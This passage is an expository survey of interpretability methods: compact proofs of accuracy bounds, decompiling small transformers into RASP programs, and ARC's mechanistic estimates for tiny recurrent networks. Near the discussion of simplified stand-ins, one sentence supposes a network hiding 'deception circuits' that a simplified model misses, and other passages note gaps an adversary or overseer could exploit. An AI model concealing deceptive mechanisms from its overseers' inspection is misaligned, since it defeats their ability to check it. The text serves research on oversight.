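The cubic proof requires checking far fewer sequences. The sequence 12, 40, 5, 38 contains two smaller numbers, 12 and 5, besides its largest and last. Changing the 5 to a second 12 and changing the 12 to a second 5 move the head's contribution to any wrong answer's lead in opposite directions, if at all. The original sequence therefore can't be harder for the network than both simplified ones, so if the network gets both of those right, it gets the original right too. This means the program needs to check only sequences with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are 87,360 such combinations, and the program tries each with every possible number of copies of the third number, assuming the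 least favourable order. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, which gives the proof its name. The proof guarantees an accuracy of 0.9531 with 2²⁵ operations, about four million times fewer than brute force.

Much of this reasoning would hold for any one-layer transformer of the same design, whatever it had learned. The sub-cubic proofs cannot examine every combination of three numbers, so they rely much more on the learned mechanism, in particular on how steeply attention falls off below the largest number. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, attending to the largest number usually puts the right answer at least 7 points ahead of every other. A smaller number could shift the scores by about 43 points if it had the head's full attention. Because it gets less attention, it can shift them by only about 13 points if it is one step below the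 largest, and about 1.1 if it is three steps below. The program therefore sets a gap, usually of 1 to 5 steps, and makes a single worst-case assumption about all numbers further below. Relying on these gaps leaves about 6.9 percent of sequences unproved.

The program also saves time by finding the worst case for different parts of the calculation separately, but this can make the bound much looser. Suppose it needs the minimum of f + g, where f = y and g = −y + z, y is either 0 or 10, and z is either 0.1 or −0.1. The sum is z, so the true minimum is −0.1. Minimising separately gives 0 for f, at y = 0, and −10.1 for g, at y = 10, for a total of −10.1. This is a valid lower bound, but it is far below the true minimum because it combines results from two different values of y.

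The mean-plus-difference trick removes most of this waste. For each y, the average of g over z is −y. The program moves this average to f, so f becomes y − y = 0 and g becomes z. The separate minima are now 0 and −0.1, and their sum is the true minimum. The trick works well when what remains of g varies little, but it can make the bound worse when the remainder varies a lot, so choosing where to use it requires knowing which parts of the network hardly depend on which numbers. The sub-cubic proof guarantees an accuracy of 0.702 with the trick, compared with 0.349 for a proof of about the same length without it.

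Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 sub-cubic variants. The table gives averages over the 151 networks for some of these strategies. The last column is explained below.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 0.9531 | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
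| Sub-cubic without the trick | 0.349 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Attention table reduced to its main pattern | 0.675 | 2²² | 2¹² |
| The same, with a cruder error bound | 0.284 | 2²² | 2¹² |
| Direct path reduced to its main pattern, cruder error bound | 0.0000034 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

The bound in the last row is vacuous. It guarantees correct answers on about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences, although the networks get nearly all of them right.

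The cubic proof's advantage over brute force grows with sequence length. Gross and colleagues trained a further 604 networks, some of them to find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. For 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, so they could only estimate the true accuracy by sampling, which gave 0.995. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 0.884.

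### Counting what the explanation leaves out

Gross and colleagues measure how much understanding a proof uses by its unexplained dimensionality, the number of values that the program has to look up because the explanation does not supply them. An unexplained part of the network that gives two values for each of 64 inputs adds 128 to the count. Brute force treats the whole network as one unexplained part, with 64 scores for each of 64⁴ sequences, or 64⁵ = 2³⁰ values. The five tables behind the cubic proof have 12,800 entries in total, consistent with its unexplained dimensionality of about 2¹⁴.

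Shorter proofs generally leave fewer dimensions unexplained, a correlation that Gross and colleagues call suggestive. Most of the drop comes with the cubic proof, which reduces the number of unexplained dimensions from 2³⁰ to 2¹⁴, but much of that proof's reduction in length comes from the network's design. Among the shorter proofs, the number varies only between about 2¹² and 2¹³, and it is the same for the proof that guarantees an accuracy of 0.702 as for the one that guarantees 0.349. It measures how much an explanation leaves out, but not whether the rest is accurate.

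The copying table gives better evidence that short proofs need understanding. Gross and colleagues know that the head copies numbers, but not how its weight matrices combine to do this. They also found no way to avoid multiplying those matrices in full, so even their shortest proofs include this step. Proofs can also reveal facts about a network. Replacing every row of the direct-path table with the average row hardly changed the guarantee, which implies that the direct path barely depends on the last number. But Gross and colleagues concede that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insight.

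### Do more faithful explanations give tighter bounds?

The 151 networks can be used to test whether faithfulness improves a guarantee when the length of the proof stays the same. Some of the sub-cubic proofs treat the attention table as a single pattern, which is more faithful for some networks than for others. The ratio of the table's largest singular value to its second largest measures how faithful this simplification is. It averages 620, with a standard deviation of 130.

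Networks with higher ratios had tighter bounds. For the group of proofs with the clearest trend, the fitted line is 0.44 + 0.0002 × ratio, with an R² of 0.41. The effect is small, since moving from one standard deviation below the average ratio to one above raises the predicted tightness only from 0.54 to 0.59. For the networks trained on longer sequences, R² ranged from 0.22 to 0.42. Some correlation is built in, because the second singular value measures part of the error that these proofs must allow for. The result supports using tightness to grade explanations of the same kind, but it is weak evidence for anything broader.

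Across all the strategies together, however, proofs that use more understanding give looser bounds. Gross and colleagues identify this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined. Using more of the explanation means compressing the network more, and any lossy compression lowers the accuracy that the proof can guarantee. A bound of 0.702 from 2 million operations may therefore reflect a better explanation than a bound of 0.9531 from 34 million, so a fair comparison has to hold either proof length or tightness fixed.

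### Why small errors add up to a vacuous bound

The attention table is the product of four weight matrices, and what remains after removing its main patterns looks like noise. In the most closely studied network, Gross and colleagues removed the leading patterns from each matrix and multiplied what was left. Entries in the same row of the resulting remainder differ by at most 1.85. On the same scale, the match score rises by about 7 from one number to the next, so the remainder has little effect.

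A program can establish that figure exactly only by multiplying out the matrices, which takes the computation that a short proof tries to avoid. Methods that need less computation have to assume the worst case for how the matrices combine. The largest singular value of the multiplied-out remainder gives an error bound of 10.7. Multiplying the largest singular values of the four separate matrices, about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, gives a bound of 43. The error could reach 43 only if each matrix sent its output in exactly the direction that the next one amplifies most, and these matrices don't do that. A measure of each matrix's size that takes even less computation gives a bound of 2,732. The match scores for all the numbers from 0 to 63 span less than 450, so a proof using that bound cannot establish that the head gives 63 a higher score than 0.

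More careful methods brought the bound down to 5.7 without multiplying out all four matrices. But these results cover only one table in a one-layer network, and in a deep network each layer's worst-case error would carry into the next. Gross and colleagues speculate that in many cases there is no short, understandable reason why random errors don't reinforce one another. If so, a better explanation would not solve this problem. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behaviour, which is the idea behind mechanistic estimates.

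### Rival explanations of group-operation networks

The method's most interesting use so far has been to compare conflicting explanations. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applied it to the dispute that Ayonrinde and Jaburi later took as the starting point for their explanatory virtues. The networks have one hidden layer of ReLUs. They receive two rearrangements of five objects and must give the rearrangement that results from combining them. Five objects have 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible input pairs.

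Chughtai and colleagues (2023) argued that such networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues (2024) argued that each neuron responds to a family of rearrangements, such as all those that send object 2 to place 4, and helps rule out answers. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found a structure that both teams had missed. In a typical case, the network's weights contain five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and each rearrangement of the objects rearranges these points in the same way. The network has at least one neuron for every pair of points.

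For inputs x and y, one such set of neurons gives a candidate answer z the score

−Σ b·ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′ × ReLU(a·(b − b′)), summed over all pairs of points b and b′.

Here ρ(g) is the matrix that moves the points as g rearranges the objects, and a is a fixed vector. If z is the right answer, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ leaves everything where it was. The product of b and b′ is then largest when they are the same point, but the ReLU gives zero in that case, so the heaviest penalties vanish. Informally, this is why the right answer scores highest, and the researchers proved that it does for certain kinds of ρ.

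The formula also makes a short proof possible, because it depends on x, y and z only through x⁻¹zy⁻¹. A network that followed it exactly would therefore perform equally well on every pair of inputs, and running it on one pair would check them all. The program builds this idealised network and calculates how far the right answer's score exceeds the others. It then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the right answer's lead is larger than the possible difference, the real network must be right.

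Wu, Jaburi and colleagues trained 100 networks. Brute force took 2.20 seconds per network and found an average accuracy of 100 percent. Their own explanation guaranteed an average of 50.4 percent in 0.75 seconds, and a program based on Stander and colleagues' explanation guaranteed 0 percent for every network. The guarantee from their own explanation was close to 100 percent for roughly half the networks and 0 for most of the others. The researchers inspected the failures and found that many of these networks did not fit the explanation. In some, the vector a varied from pair to pair, and in others, some pairs of points had no neuron. They noticed these exceptions only when they tried to prove the bounds.

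A guarantee of 0 percent counts against an explanation much less than a guarantee near 100 percent counts for one, because turning an informal explanation into a program involves choices that can weaken the guarantee. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues wrote the programs for both their own explanation and the rival one, and they acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions about the rival may have been needlessly harsh. Every network they examined had both properties reported by the two earlier teams, and the pattern they found in a single neuron's input weights is logically equivalent to those two properties combined, so the earlier explanations were more incomplete than wrong.

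Stander and colleagues had altered activations and found effects consistent with their account, but these tests did not settle whether it was correct. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which the account could not hold, and the results again appeared to support it. The new explanation also accounts for why networks learn one kind of four-dimensional matrix more often than another of the same size, which the other explanations had left open. On this explanation, networks favor the first kind because a complete set needs only 25 neurons, compared with 100 for the second.

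### Later work and larger networks

Yip and colleagues (2024) extended compact proofs to networks that do modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. They found that the ReLUs in effect approximate an integral by a sum, and used this to bound the network's error with computation that grows only linearly.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead uses the kind of verifier that checks sufficient feature sets. It searches for circuits with guarantees proved over continuous ranges of inputs and of the values that replace the rest of the network, and it also gives guarantees that the circuits are minimal. This automates the search, but only for networks that current verifiers can handle. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (August 2026), both approaches still work only on small models.

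Gross and colleagues argue that proofs are hard to extend to larger networks because interpretability research has not produced a faithful understanding of those networks. Their analysis of compounding errors casts some doubt on this. If there is no short explanation for why errors cancel, researchers could understand everything about a network that can be stated briefly and still have no useful guarantee of its accuracy.

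### What an overseer gains from a bound on average accuracy

An overseer who wants to know a network's average accuracy on random sequences can test a sample. In a test of 10,000 sequences, a network with an accuracy of 99.92 percent would make about 8 mistakes, and the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points. The cubic proof guarantees an accuracy of only 95.31 percent, so the network could still be wrong on up to about 787,000 of the 16.8 million sequences.

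The proof improves on sampling by covering particular inputs with certainty. The program works case by case, so it can give the average and also list the cases where the network is proved to be right. An overseer who expects some numbers to come up more often than others can reweight the cases and get a guarantee for those conditions. Inputs outside the list have no guarantee, and an adversary who knew which they were could choose only from them.

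A low bound is also easy to misread. A bound of 0.349 could alarm an auditor, although the networks behind it are more than 99.9 percent accurate. It shows how much accuracy the proof could establish, and it falls short because the explanation has gaps and the proof must assume the worst case. The explanation itself is more helpful for finding faults. Someone who knows that the head copies small numbers unreliably will test sequences such as 3, 5, 1, 2, which a random sample would rarely include.

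Proofs can also be used to grade explanations that a machine has written. Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), a set of slides from the same research group, says one reason to want a numerical measure of understanding is that if advanced AI were available tomorrow, people would need a trustworthy way to automate the search for explanations. A proof's guarantee holds no matter who proposed the explanation, so a false explanation gets no better grade for being persuasive.

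All of these uses require an exact definition of a correct answer. The definition takes one line when the task is to find the largest of four numbers, but for a language model that gives medical advice, an overseer would have to define good advice precisely enough for a program to check it on every possible question.

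## Transformers translated into short programs

Gross and colleagues worked out by hand how their transformers find the largest number, then wrote programs to prove it. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, automated most of the first step for small transformers. Their method turns a trained network into a program, often under ten lines long, in a language whose operations mirror attention. They call this decompiling, after the tools that turn machine code back into readable source code. The program comes without a proof, and the evidence for it is how often its output matches the network's.

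### Earlier attempts to turn networks into programs

Recurrent networks read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a list of numbers, the hidden state, after each one. Researchers can simplify such a network by grouping similar hidden states into clusters and treating each cluster as one state of an automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and rules for moving between them. A network that tracks whether it has read an odd or even number of 1s would reduce to an automaton with two states. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) cites work of this kind going back to 1996.

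Transformers use attention instead of a single running state, and in 2021 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed a programming language, RASP, to suit them. According to *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024), writing in RASP puts programmers in the transformer's position. Tracr, a compiler published in 2023, turns RASP programs into transformer weights, and *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) attempts to recover the programs from those weights. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen modified the transformer so that it could be converted into a program after training.

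All of these transformers were built to be readable. Huang and colleagues instead decompile GPT-2-style transformers trained in the standard way. They were testing a conjecture from earlier theoretical work that a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones if a short RASP program can solve the task. The theory did not establish that trained networks contain such programs.

### Select, aggregate and element-wise operations

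Huang and colleagues use a dialect called D-RASP. It starts with two variables, which record the token at each position and the position's number, and builds everything else with four operations.

Select compares positions. For a position i and each position s up to and including i, it computes a score

α(i, s) = q(i)ᵀ A k(s),

where q and k are variables and A is a table of numbers. If q and k are both the token variable, the score is just the entry of A in the row for the token at i and the column for the token at s.

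Aggregate uses the scores to mix another variable, x, as an attention head mixes values:

v(i) = Σₛ wᵢₛ x(s), with wᵢₛ = exp α(i, s) / Σₜ exp α(i, t).

Without a selector, every position has the same weight, so the result is a plain average. For the string "o b r o" between a start marker and a separator, the average of the token variable at the separator is 2/6 for o and 1/6 for each of the other four symbols.

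An element-wise operation applies a function to each position separately, as the layers between attention layers do. One network learned which symbols may come next in a string of brackets nested at most four deep. Its program first averages the tokens, which gives the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers. Every string has exactly one start marker, so the marker's share equals the share of a single token. The element-wise operation then allows another opening bracket only if the opening share exceeds the closing share by less than four times the start marker's share.

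The last operation, project, converts a variable into a score for each possible output.

### The exact translation

The translation keeps every layer's contributions separate instead of adding them into one running total for each token. It has one variable for every path by which information can reach a given point. A network with one layer and one attention head becomes a 13-line program. Four of the lines are selectors, because the query and the key can each use either the token or the position.

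The number of lines grows very quickly with depth. In a network with four heads per layer, each head adds a new version of every existing variable, so two variables become ten. A separate element-wise operation on each of the ten brings the total to 20. Each further layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, so the fourth layer starts with 2,000. Each of its four heads needs a selector for every pair of variables, which takes 4 × 2,000², or 16 million, lines. Huang and colleagues report a total of 16,201,616 lines for this network. Splitting the element-wise operations by variable is an approximation, and without the split their counting rule gives 331,700 lines.

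The translation also depends on an assumption about layer normalisation, a step that subtracts the mean from a token's list of numbers and divides by the standard deviation. The division makes each contribution's effect depend on all the others. Suppose one contribution is (3, −3). Its standard deviation is 3, so normalisation gives (1, −1). Adding a second contribution of (3, −3) brings the total to (6, −6), which also becomes (1, −1), so each contribution now counts for half as much. Huang and colleagues therefore replace the divisor with a constant.

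Huang and colleagues prove that if this replacement makes no difference to a network, the program gives the same outputs as the network and its variables reproduce the running total at every layer. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, such a program is both behaviourally and explanatorily faithful. For real networks, Huang and colleagues learn the constants by training, and accept the assumption if the altered network still gives the original's answers on at least 90 percent of inputs. The program therefore matches the altered network exactly, but may not always match the original.

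### Pruning and replacement by primitives

To shorten the program, Huang and colleagues give each connection in the network a gate, a number between 0 and 1. They train the gates to keep the pruned network's output probabilities close to the original's while leaving as few connections as possible. A learned constant replaces whatever a closed gate removes. The procedure prunes whole components first, then paths, then individual selectors, which avoids writing out millions of lines. The researchers repeat it with different penalties on size and choose the shortest resulting program that passes the 90 percent test.

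The method then tries to replace the learned tables and functions with primitives, which are simple operations from a library. One primitive selects the position just before the current one. Another selects positions where key and query are equal, and a third sets a variable's largest entry to 1 and the rest to 0. The method keeps a primitive if the program still agrees with the network nearly as often as before.

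The library of primitives covered only 34 percent of the select operations, 30 percent of the projections and 19 percent of the element-wise operations in the published programs. The rest are either tables of learned numbers, which further training pushes towards zeros and whole numbers, or small neural networks, which a person has to interpret by looking at sample inputs and outputs. The rule for nested brackets above is one such interpretation.

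### A program that copies a string

One extracted program copies a string in which no number occurs twice. In the example, the input is a start marker, the numbers 1, 3, 4, 2 and a separator, and the network must write 1, 3, 4, 2 and an end marker. The table shows what each line of the program does after the network has written 1 and 3.

| Line | Operation | Result at the 3 just written |
|---|---|---|
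| 1 | Select the position immediately before the current one | The 1 just written |
| 2 | Aggregate tokens, so that each position holds its predecessor | 1 |
| 3 | Select positions whose predecessor equals the current token | The 4 in the input, whose predecessor is 3 |
| 4 | Aggregate the token found there | 4 |
| 5 | Project it to output scores, ignoring the markers | 4 scores highest |
| 6 | Add a small constant score for the end marker | 4 still scores highest |
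| 7 | Add up the scores and convert them to probabilities | 4 |

Line 3 has an exception for the separator, where it selects the position after the start marker, so the copy begins with 1. After the final 2, line 3 selects the separator, because the separator comes right after 2 in the input. Line 5 ignores markers, so the constant in line 6 determines the output and the copy ends.

The program also gives an ambiguous result for some strings outside the task. In 1, 3, 4, 3, 2, the number 3 comes before both 4 and 2, so line 3 selects both and the program does not determine which comes next. An overseer who reads the program would know to test the network on repeated numbers, which its training data never contained.

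### Which networks could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained networks with one to four layers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each task they kept the network that did best on the longer inputs, and for some tasks they kept a few others for comparison. Networks for eight of the eleven algorithmic tasks, including sorting, counting and copying, generalised to the longer inputs, and the method decompiled networks for all eight. The method failed on the other three tasks: copying strings with repeats, binary addition, and deciding whether the number of 1s is even. The addition network was right on only half of the short inputs, so there may have been no complete algorithm to extract.

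Network depth had little effect on the final program. For finding the most frequent character in a string, the program for a one-layer network started at 56 lines and the program for a four-layer network at 16,201,616. Both shrank to the same three lines, which average the tokens, use each character's share as its score, and convert the scores to probabilities.

The other tests used 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by simple rules. Networks generalised on 14 of them, and the method decompiled nine. Three of those nine are very easy. One program always gives the same output, and two use only the current symbol to look up which symbols can come next, without attention.

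All five networks that the method failed to decompile were perfectly accurate at every tested length. The method decompiled networks for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep but failed for depth 3, where the altered layer normalisation changed too many answers. This suggests that decompilation can fail even when a network solves a task reliably, by a method that might well be simple. Huang and colleagues regard failure to decompile as a finding about the network, since a model that relies on heuristics may contain no short program. That is plausible for the networks that did not generalise, and theory predicts it for one of the five languages.

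Repeated training runs further weaken the link between whether a network generalises and whether the method can decompile it. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks for each of the eight algorithmic tasks, changing only the random seed. On the task of finding the most frequent character, all ten gave the same program, although the pruned networks were wired in seven different ways. On a task with three interleaved strings of bits, however, the method decompiled two networks even though none of the ten generalised. All ten networks generalised on a task of copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols recurs, but the method decompiled only seven.

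A program can also become outdated as the network trains further. An early version of one network trained on that last task matched pairs of symbols using attention alone. After more training, its accuracy was about the same, but its program combined three symbols at a time in an element-wise operation.

### What a 90 percent match leaves unexplained

Match accuracy is the proportion of inputs on which the program and the network give the same answer at every position that counts. This is strict in that a single different token in a long output makes the whole input a mismatch. But a program needs only 90 percent to pass, wherever the mismatches fall. Most tasks used all lengths up to 150 equally often, so a program that was wrong on every string longer than 135 could still pass.

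The threshold applies after pruning, and replacement by primitives can lower the match again. The table gives results for some of the published programs.

| Task | Layers and heads per layer | Lines | Match after pruning | Final match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character | 4 and 4 | 3 | 98% | 100% |
| Copying without repeats | 2 and 1 | 7 | 92% | 94% |
| Sorting | 1 and 1 | 5 | 95% | 90% |
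| Counting from one number to another | 1 and 4 | 10 | 90% | 92% |
| The same | 2 and 4 | 11 | 94% | 86% |
| Most frequent bit in three interleaved strings | 4 and 1 | 7 | 97% | 97% |
| The same | 2 and 2 | about 20 | 92% | 80% |

A high match is also weaker evidence than it seems when the network is nearly perfect, because any correct sorting program would match a network that sorts correctly, whatever method either used. The extracted program is connected to the network because it was derived from the network's weights, but some steps weaken that connection. The method trains new element-wise functions to replace the originals. It also adjusts the remaining tables to give the right answers to the task, checking only that the match with the network does not fall too far. The program for brackets nested 12 deep was right on 92 percent of inputs after pruning and on 100 percent at the end.

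The final program copies 100 percent of strings correctly and the network at least 99 percent, so they should agree on nearly all of them, but the reported match is 94 percent. The accuracy and match figures may come from different measurements.

Line counts also omit the size of a program's variables and tables. The nine-line program that combines three symbols has a variable with one entry for every possible triple, which comes to 8,000 entries with 16 symbols and four markers. A single select line compares these entries using a table of 64 million numbers. A person can describe the table's regular pattern in a sentence, but that description is a further simplification that the match accuracy does not test.

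The choice is therefore between a long program that reproduces every step of the altered network but that nobody could read, and a short, readable one that an overseer can use to decide which inputs to try. The short program can be wrong about one input in ten, and the overseer cannot tell from it which ones. Huang and colleagues did not test whether other people could predict a network's mistakes from its program.

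### Simplified stand-ins on new data

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues showed why agreement on familiar inputs is not enough. They trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep, and tested whether the networks could close each bracket with the right type. They then simplified the second attention layer, which finds the most recent unclosed bracket. One simplification reduced the layer's queries and keys to a few dimensions, and another replaced each query and key with the centre of the nearest cluster, much as in the older work on automata. They fitted both simplifications to 1,000 training strings.

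With only four dimensions, the simplified network matched the original's answers on nearly 100 percent of strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. An overseer who studied the simplified version would have underestimated the original's accuracy on new patterns.

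A simplified model can also do better than the original. Friedman and colleagues made the attention head put all its weight on the highest-scoring position, a change that does not depend on any data. This version was faithful on new patterns, but on strings nested more deeply than in training it did slightly better than the original, which was right about 75 percent of the time. They also found gaps between simplified and original versions of larger models that complete computer code, most clearly where a prediction depends on using one feature precisely.

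Huang and colleagues partly address this concern. They trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and required the programs to match the networks on inputs of up to 150, so the programs cover behaviour outside the networks' training range. But they also used inputs of up to 150 tokens to fit the programs, whereas Friedman and colleagues tested their stand-ins on kinds of input not used to fit them.

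One of Huang and colleagues' own experiments comes closer to that test. They took six networks that were nearly perfect on short inputs but poor on long ones, and fitted the simplified versions to short inputs only. Three of the six passed the 90 percent test on short inputs. Their programs did not match the networks on longer inputs, where layer normalisation began to matter, so the programs would not explain why the networks fail there.

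Inputs can also be new in ways other than length. The test strings were random, so they could miss rare failures. The network scored 100 percent at all lengths on one formal language equivalent to a memory task known to be difficult for transformers. Huang and colleagues suggest that this may be because they had not designed a hard test set. *Position* (2026) recommends changing the data so that the proposed mechanism still works and competing shortcuts fail. A readable program helps in designing such tests. For example, the program for brackets nested two deep gives opening and closing brackets unequal weight. Earlier work found that this imbalance may cause errors on very long strings, though the program makes none on strings of up to 150 tokens.

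The most serious mistake an overseer could make would be to judge a network safe because a simplified model of it looks harmless. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who finds no "deception circuits" in a simplified model, though the original may still contain them.

### Whether the method could reach language models

Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a short RASP program, because its training data covers too much, from grammar to facts about the world. But they find it plausible that language models contain short subprograms for particular tasks. As evidence they cite induction heads, pairs of attention heads that work like the copying program above, which other researchers have found in real language models. They leave the search for such subprograms to future work.

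Layer normalisation would be one obstacle. Huang and colleagues cite Baroni and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned language models to work without its division step, with little loss of performance, but a program extracted afterwards would describe the fine-tuned model rather than the original. Testing match accuracy would also require a set of inputs to which the subprogram is supposed to apply. The researchers could generate those inputs at random for sorting, but for a subprogram inside a language model they would first have to find out when the model uses it.

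## Tiny recurrent networks that resist full explanation

A mechanistic estimate is a figure for a network's average behaviour that is deduced from its parameters rather than measured on sample runs. Unlike a compact proof, it has no worst-case guarantee and is only meant to be close. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, proposes that explaining why a trained network performs well means producing a mechanistic estimate of its performance. ARC previously called such estimates heuristic arguments or heuristic explanations. ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) applies the proposal to a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The largest one that ARC's researchers believe they more or less understand has 32.

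### Deduction compared with sampling

Sampling estimates a network's accuracy by running it on random inputs and assuming that the rest are similar. A mechanistic estimate cannot rely on that assumption. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference with a network whose weights initially suggest an average output of 0. Suppose the network takes ten-bit inputs, of which there are 1,024, and outputs 1 on all 100 that someone tries. Sampling puts the average at 1. The mechanistic estimate is 100/1,024, or about 0.1, because nothing yet known about the network's structure connects those 100 inputs to the other 924. Raising the estimate to 1 requires finding a reason in the weights why the output is always 1.

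A mechanistic estimate can also be nearly useless. If a network must choose among ten positions, we can estimate its accuracy at 10 percent without looking at its weights, and that still counts as a mechanistic estimate. ARC therefore grades estimates in two ways.

One measure is the squared error of a mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy for a given amount of computation, with random sampling as the baseline. For a network that is right 95.3 percent of the time, an estimate from 100 sample runs is typically off by about 2 percentage points, and one from 10,000 runs by about 0.2. A mechanistic estimate that uses as much computation as 10,000 runs should be at least as accurate as the sampling estimate.

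ARC conjectures that this is always possible, and calls the conjecture the matching sampling principle. For every network design there should be an estimator G, a program that receives the network's weights, an explanation no longer (up to a constant factor) than the list of weights, and a tolerance ε. In about the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times, G should produce an estimate with

(G − average output)² ≤ ε² × variance of the output,

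which is the squared error expected from 1/ε² random samples. The word "mechanistic" in the conjecture still has no formal definition.

The argument for the conjecture is that a large enough discrepancy must have a cause. Suppose the layout of a logical circuit with 100 input bits suggests that it outputs 1 half the time, but it actually does so 49 percent of the time. About 10,000 samples would reveal the gap. If the gap arises because parts of the circuit share inputs, the explanation can include that fact. If it arises because only ten of the bits matter and the circuit happens to output 0 more often across their 1,024 combinations, the explanation can identify the ten bits and the estimator can check the combinations.

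As stated so far, the requirement allows an explanation that just contains the answer. ARC's full version prevents this by requiring the explanation to be written before the question is known. The estimator then uses the explanation to answer a randomly chosen question about the network. A further version requires that a program can find the explanation in about the time it took to train the network, since an explanation that can't be found is useless.

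ARC's other method, surprise accounting, measures in bits how much coincidence an explanation leaves unexplained. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so one coin landing heads carries 1 bit and ten heads in a row carry 10. The total includes the surprise in the results of any checks, plus any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy given the estimate. Some coincidence is expected because training selected these weights from a vast number of alternatives. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is at most the number of bits of selection that training applied.

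### The 10-parameter network

The networks that ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They are recurrent, and each number they read updates their hidden activations h:

new h = ReLU(W h + u x),

where x is the number just read and W and u hold weights. After the last number, a third set of weights converts h into a score for every position, and the position with the highest score is the answer. The numbers come from a standard normal distribution.

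The smallest network in the study has two hidden neurons and must find the smaller of two numbers. It has two weights in u, four in W and four for the scores. It makes about one mistake in 13,000 inputs.

A perfect version the researchers built by hand shows how the method works. Each number enters the first neuron with weight +1 and the second with weight −1. At the next step, each neuron passes its activation to the other with weight +1 and to itself with weight −1. The first neuron raises the score of the first position and lowers that of the second, and the second neuron does the opposite. For the sequence 3, 5, the activations after the first number are 3 and 0. After the second number, the first neuron has −3 + 5 = 2, and the second has 3 − 5 = −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. The scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position.

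The trained network's weights are not as neat, so its explanation has to show that the differences rarely matter. The researchers first rescale the neurons so that the weights in u are exactly +1 and −1, which changes no output. All ten weights then have the same signs as in the hand-built network. The weights from each neuron to itself lie between −1 and 0, and those between the neurons are at least 1. It follows that the second position's score minus the first's always has the form

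a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with a₀ and a₁ both positive.

The values of a₀ and a₁ change only where a ReLU switches on or off. These changes divide the (x₀, x₁) plane into six wedges that meet at the origin, and the formula is linear within each wedge.

In four of the wedges, comparing a₀ with a₁ is enough to show that the network is always right. The line x₀ = x₁ runs through the other two. In these wedges, a₀ and a₁ agree to within about 1 part in 2,048, so the network changes its answer along a line tilted slightly from the correct one and errs only on inputs between the two lines. The slivers between the lines together span about 1/2,048 of a radian of the circle's 2π radians. Normally distributed inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the estimated error rate is 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. The deduction took a handful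 of operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to get as close.

The surprise totals about 40 bits. The signs of ten weights, and whether four of them exceed 1 in size, account for 14 bits. Comparing the coefficients in four wedges adds 4 bits, and finding them equal to 1 part in 2¹¹ in the other two adds 11 bits for each wedge. Almost no surprise remains after that, because the calculation is nearly exact. ARC judges that 40 bits plausibly matches the selection that training applied, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, and counting one bit per sign assumes that plus and minus were equally likely beforehand.

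Checking wedge by wedge would not count as understanding a much deeper network, because the number of linear pieces grows exponentially with depth. The surprise would soon exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights, which is the most selection training could have applied.

### From 32 parameters to 432

The 32-parameter network has four hidden neurons, reads three numbers and is right 98.5 percent of the time. The researchers found approximate symmetries among its weights that reduced the number of separate checks. Their choice of which symmetries to use affected how much computation they needed to estimate the accuracy, and they could roughly match the efficiency of sampling. They think they more or less fully understand this network, but they are less sure of that than they are for the smaller one.

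The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 percent of the time. It has too many linear pieces to check, so the researchers looked for learned features. After rescaling, they found that neurons 2 and 4 work almost independently of the rest. Neuron 2 holds the largest number read before the latest one (or zero, if they were all negative), and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds neuron 2's value. After the sequence 3, 7, the two neurons hold 3 and 4, which add up to the maximum so far. If the next number is 5, they hold 7 and 0.

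Neurons 6 and 7 build on this pair. Neuron 7 holds the maximum minus the latest number, which is 2 after 3, 7, 5. Neuron 6 holds the same difference but with the number before the latest left out of the maximum. Without the 7, the maximum is 5, so neuron 6 holds 0. Neuron 1 leaves out the number before that. These features suit the task because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the maximum then drops to the second largest.

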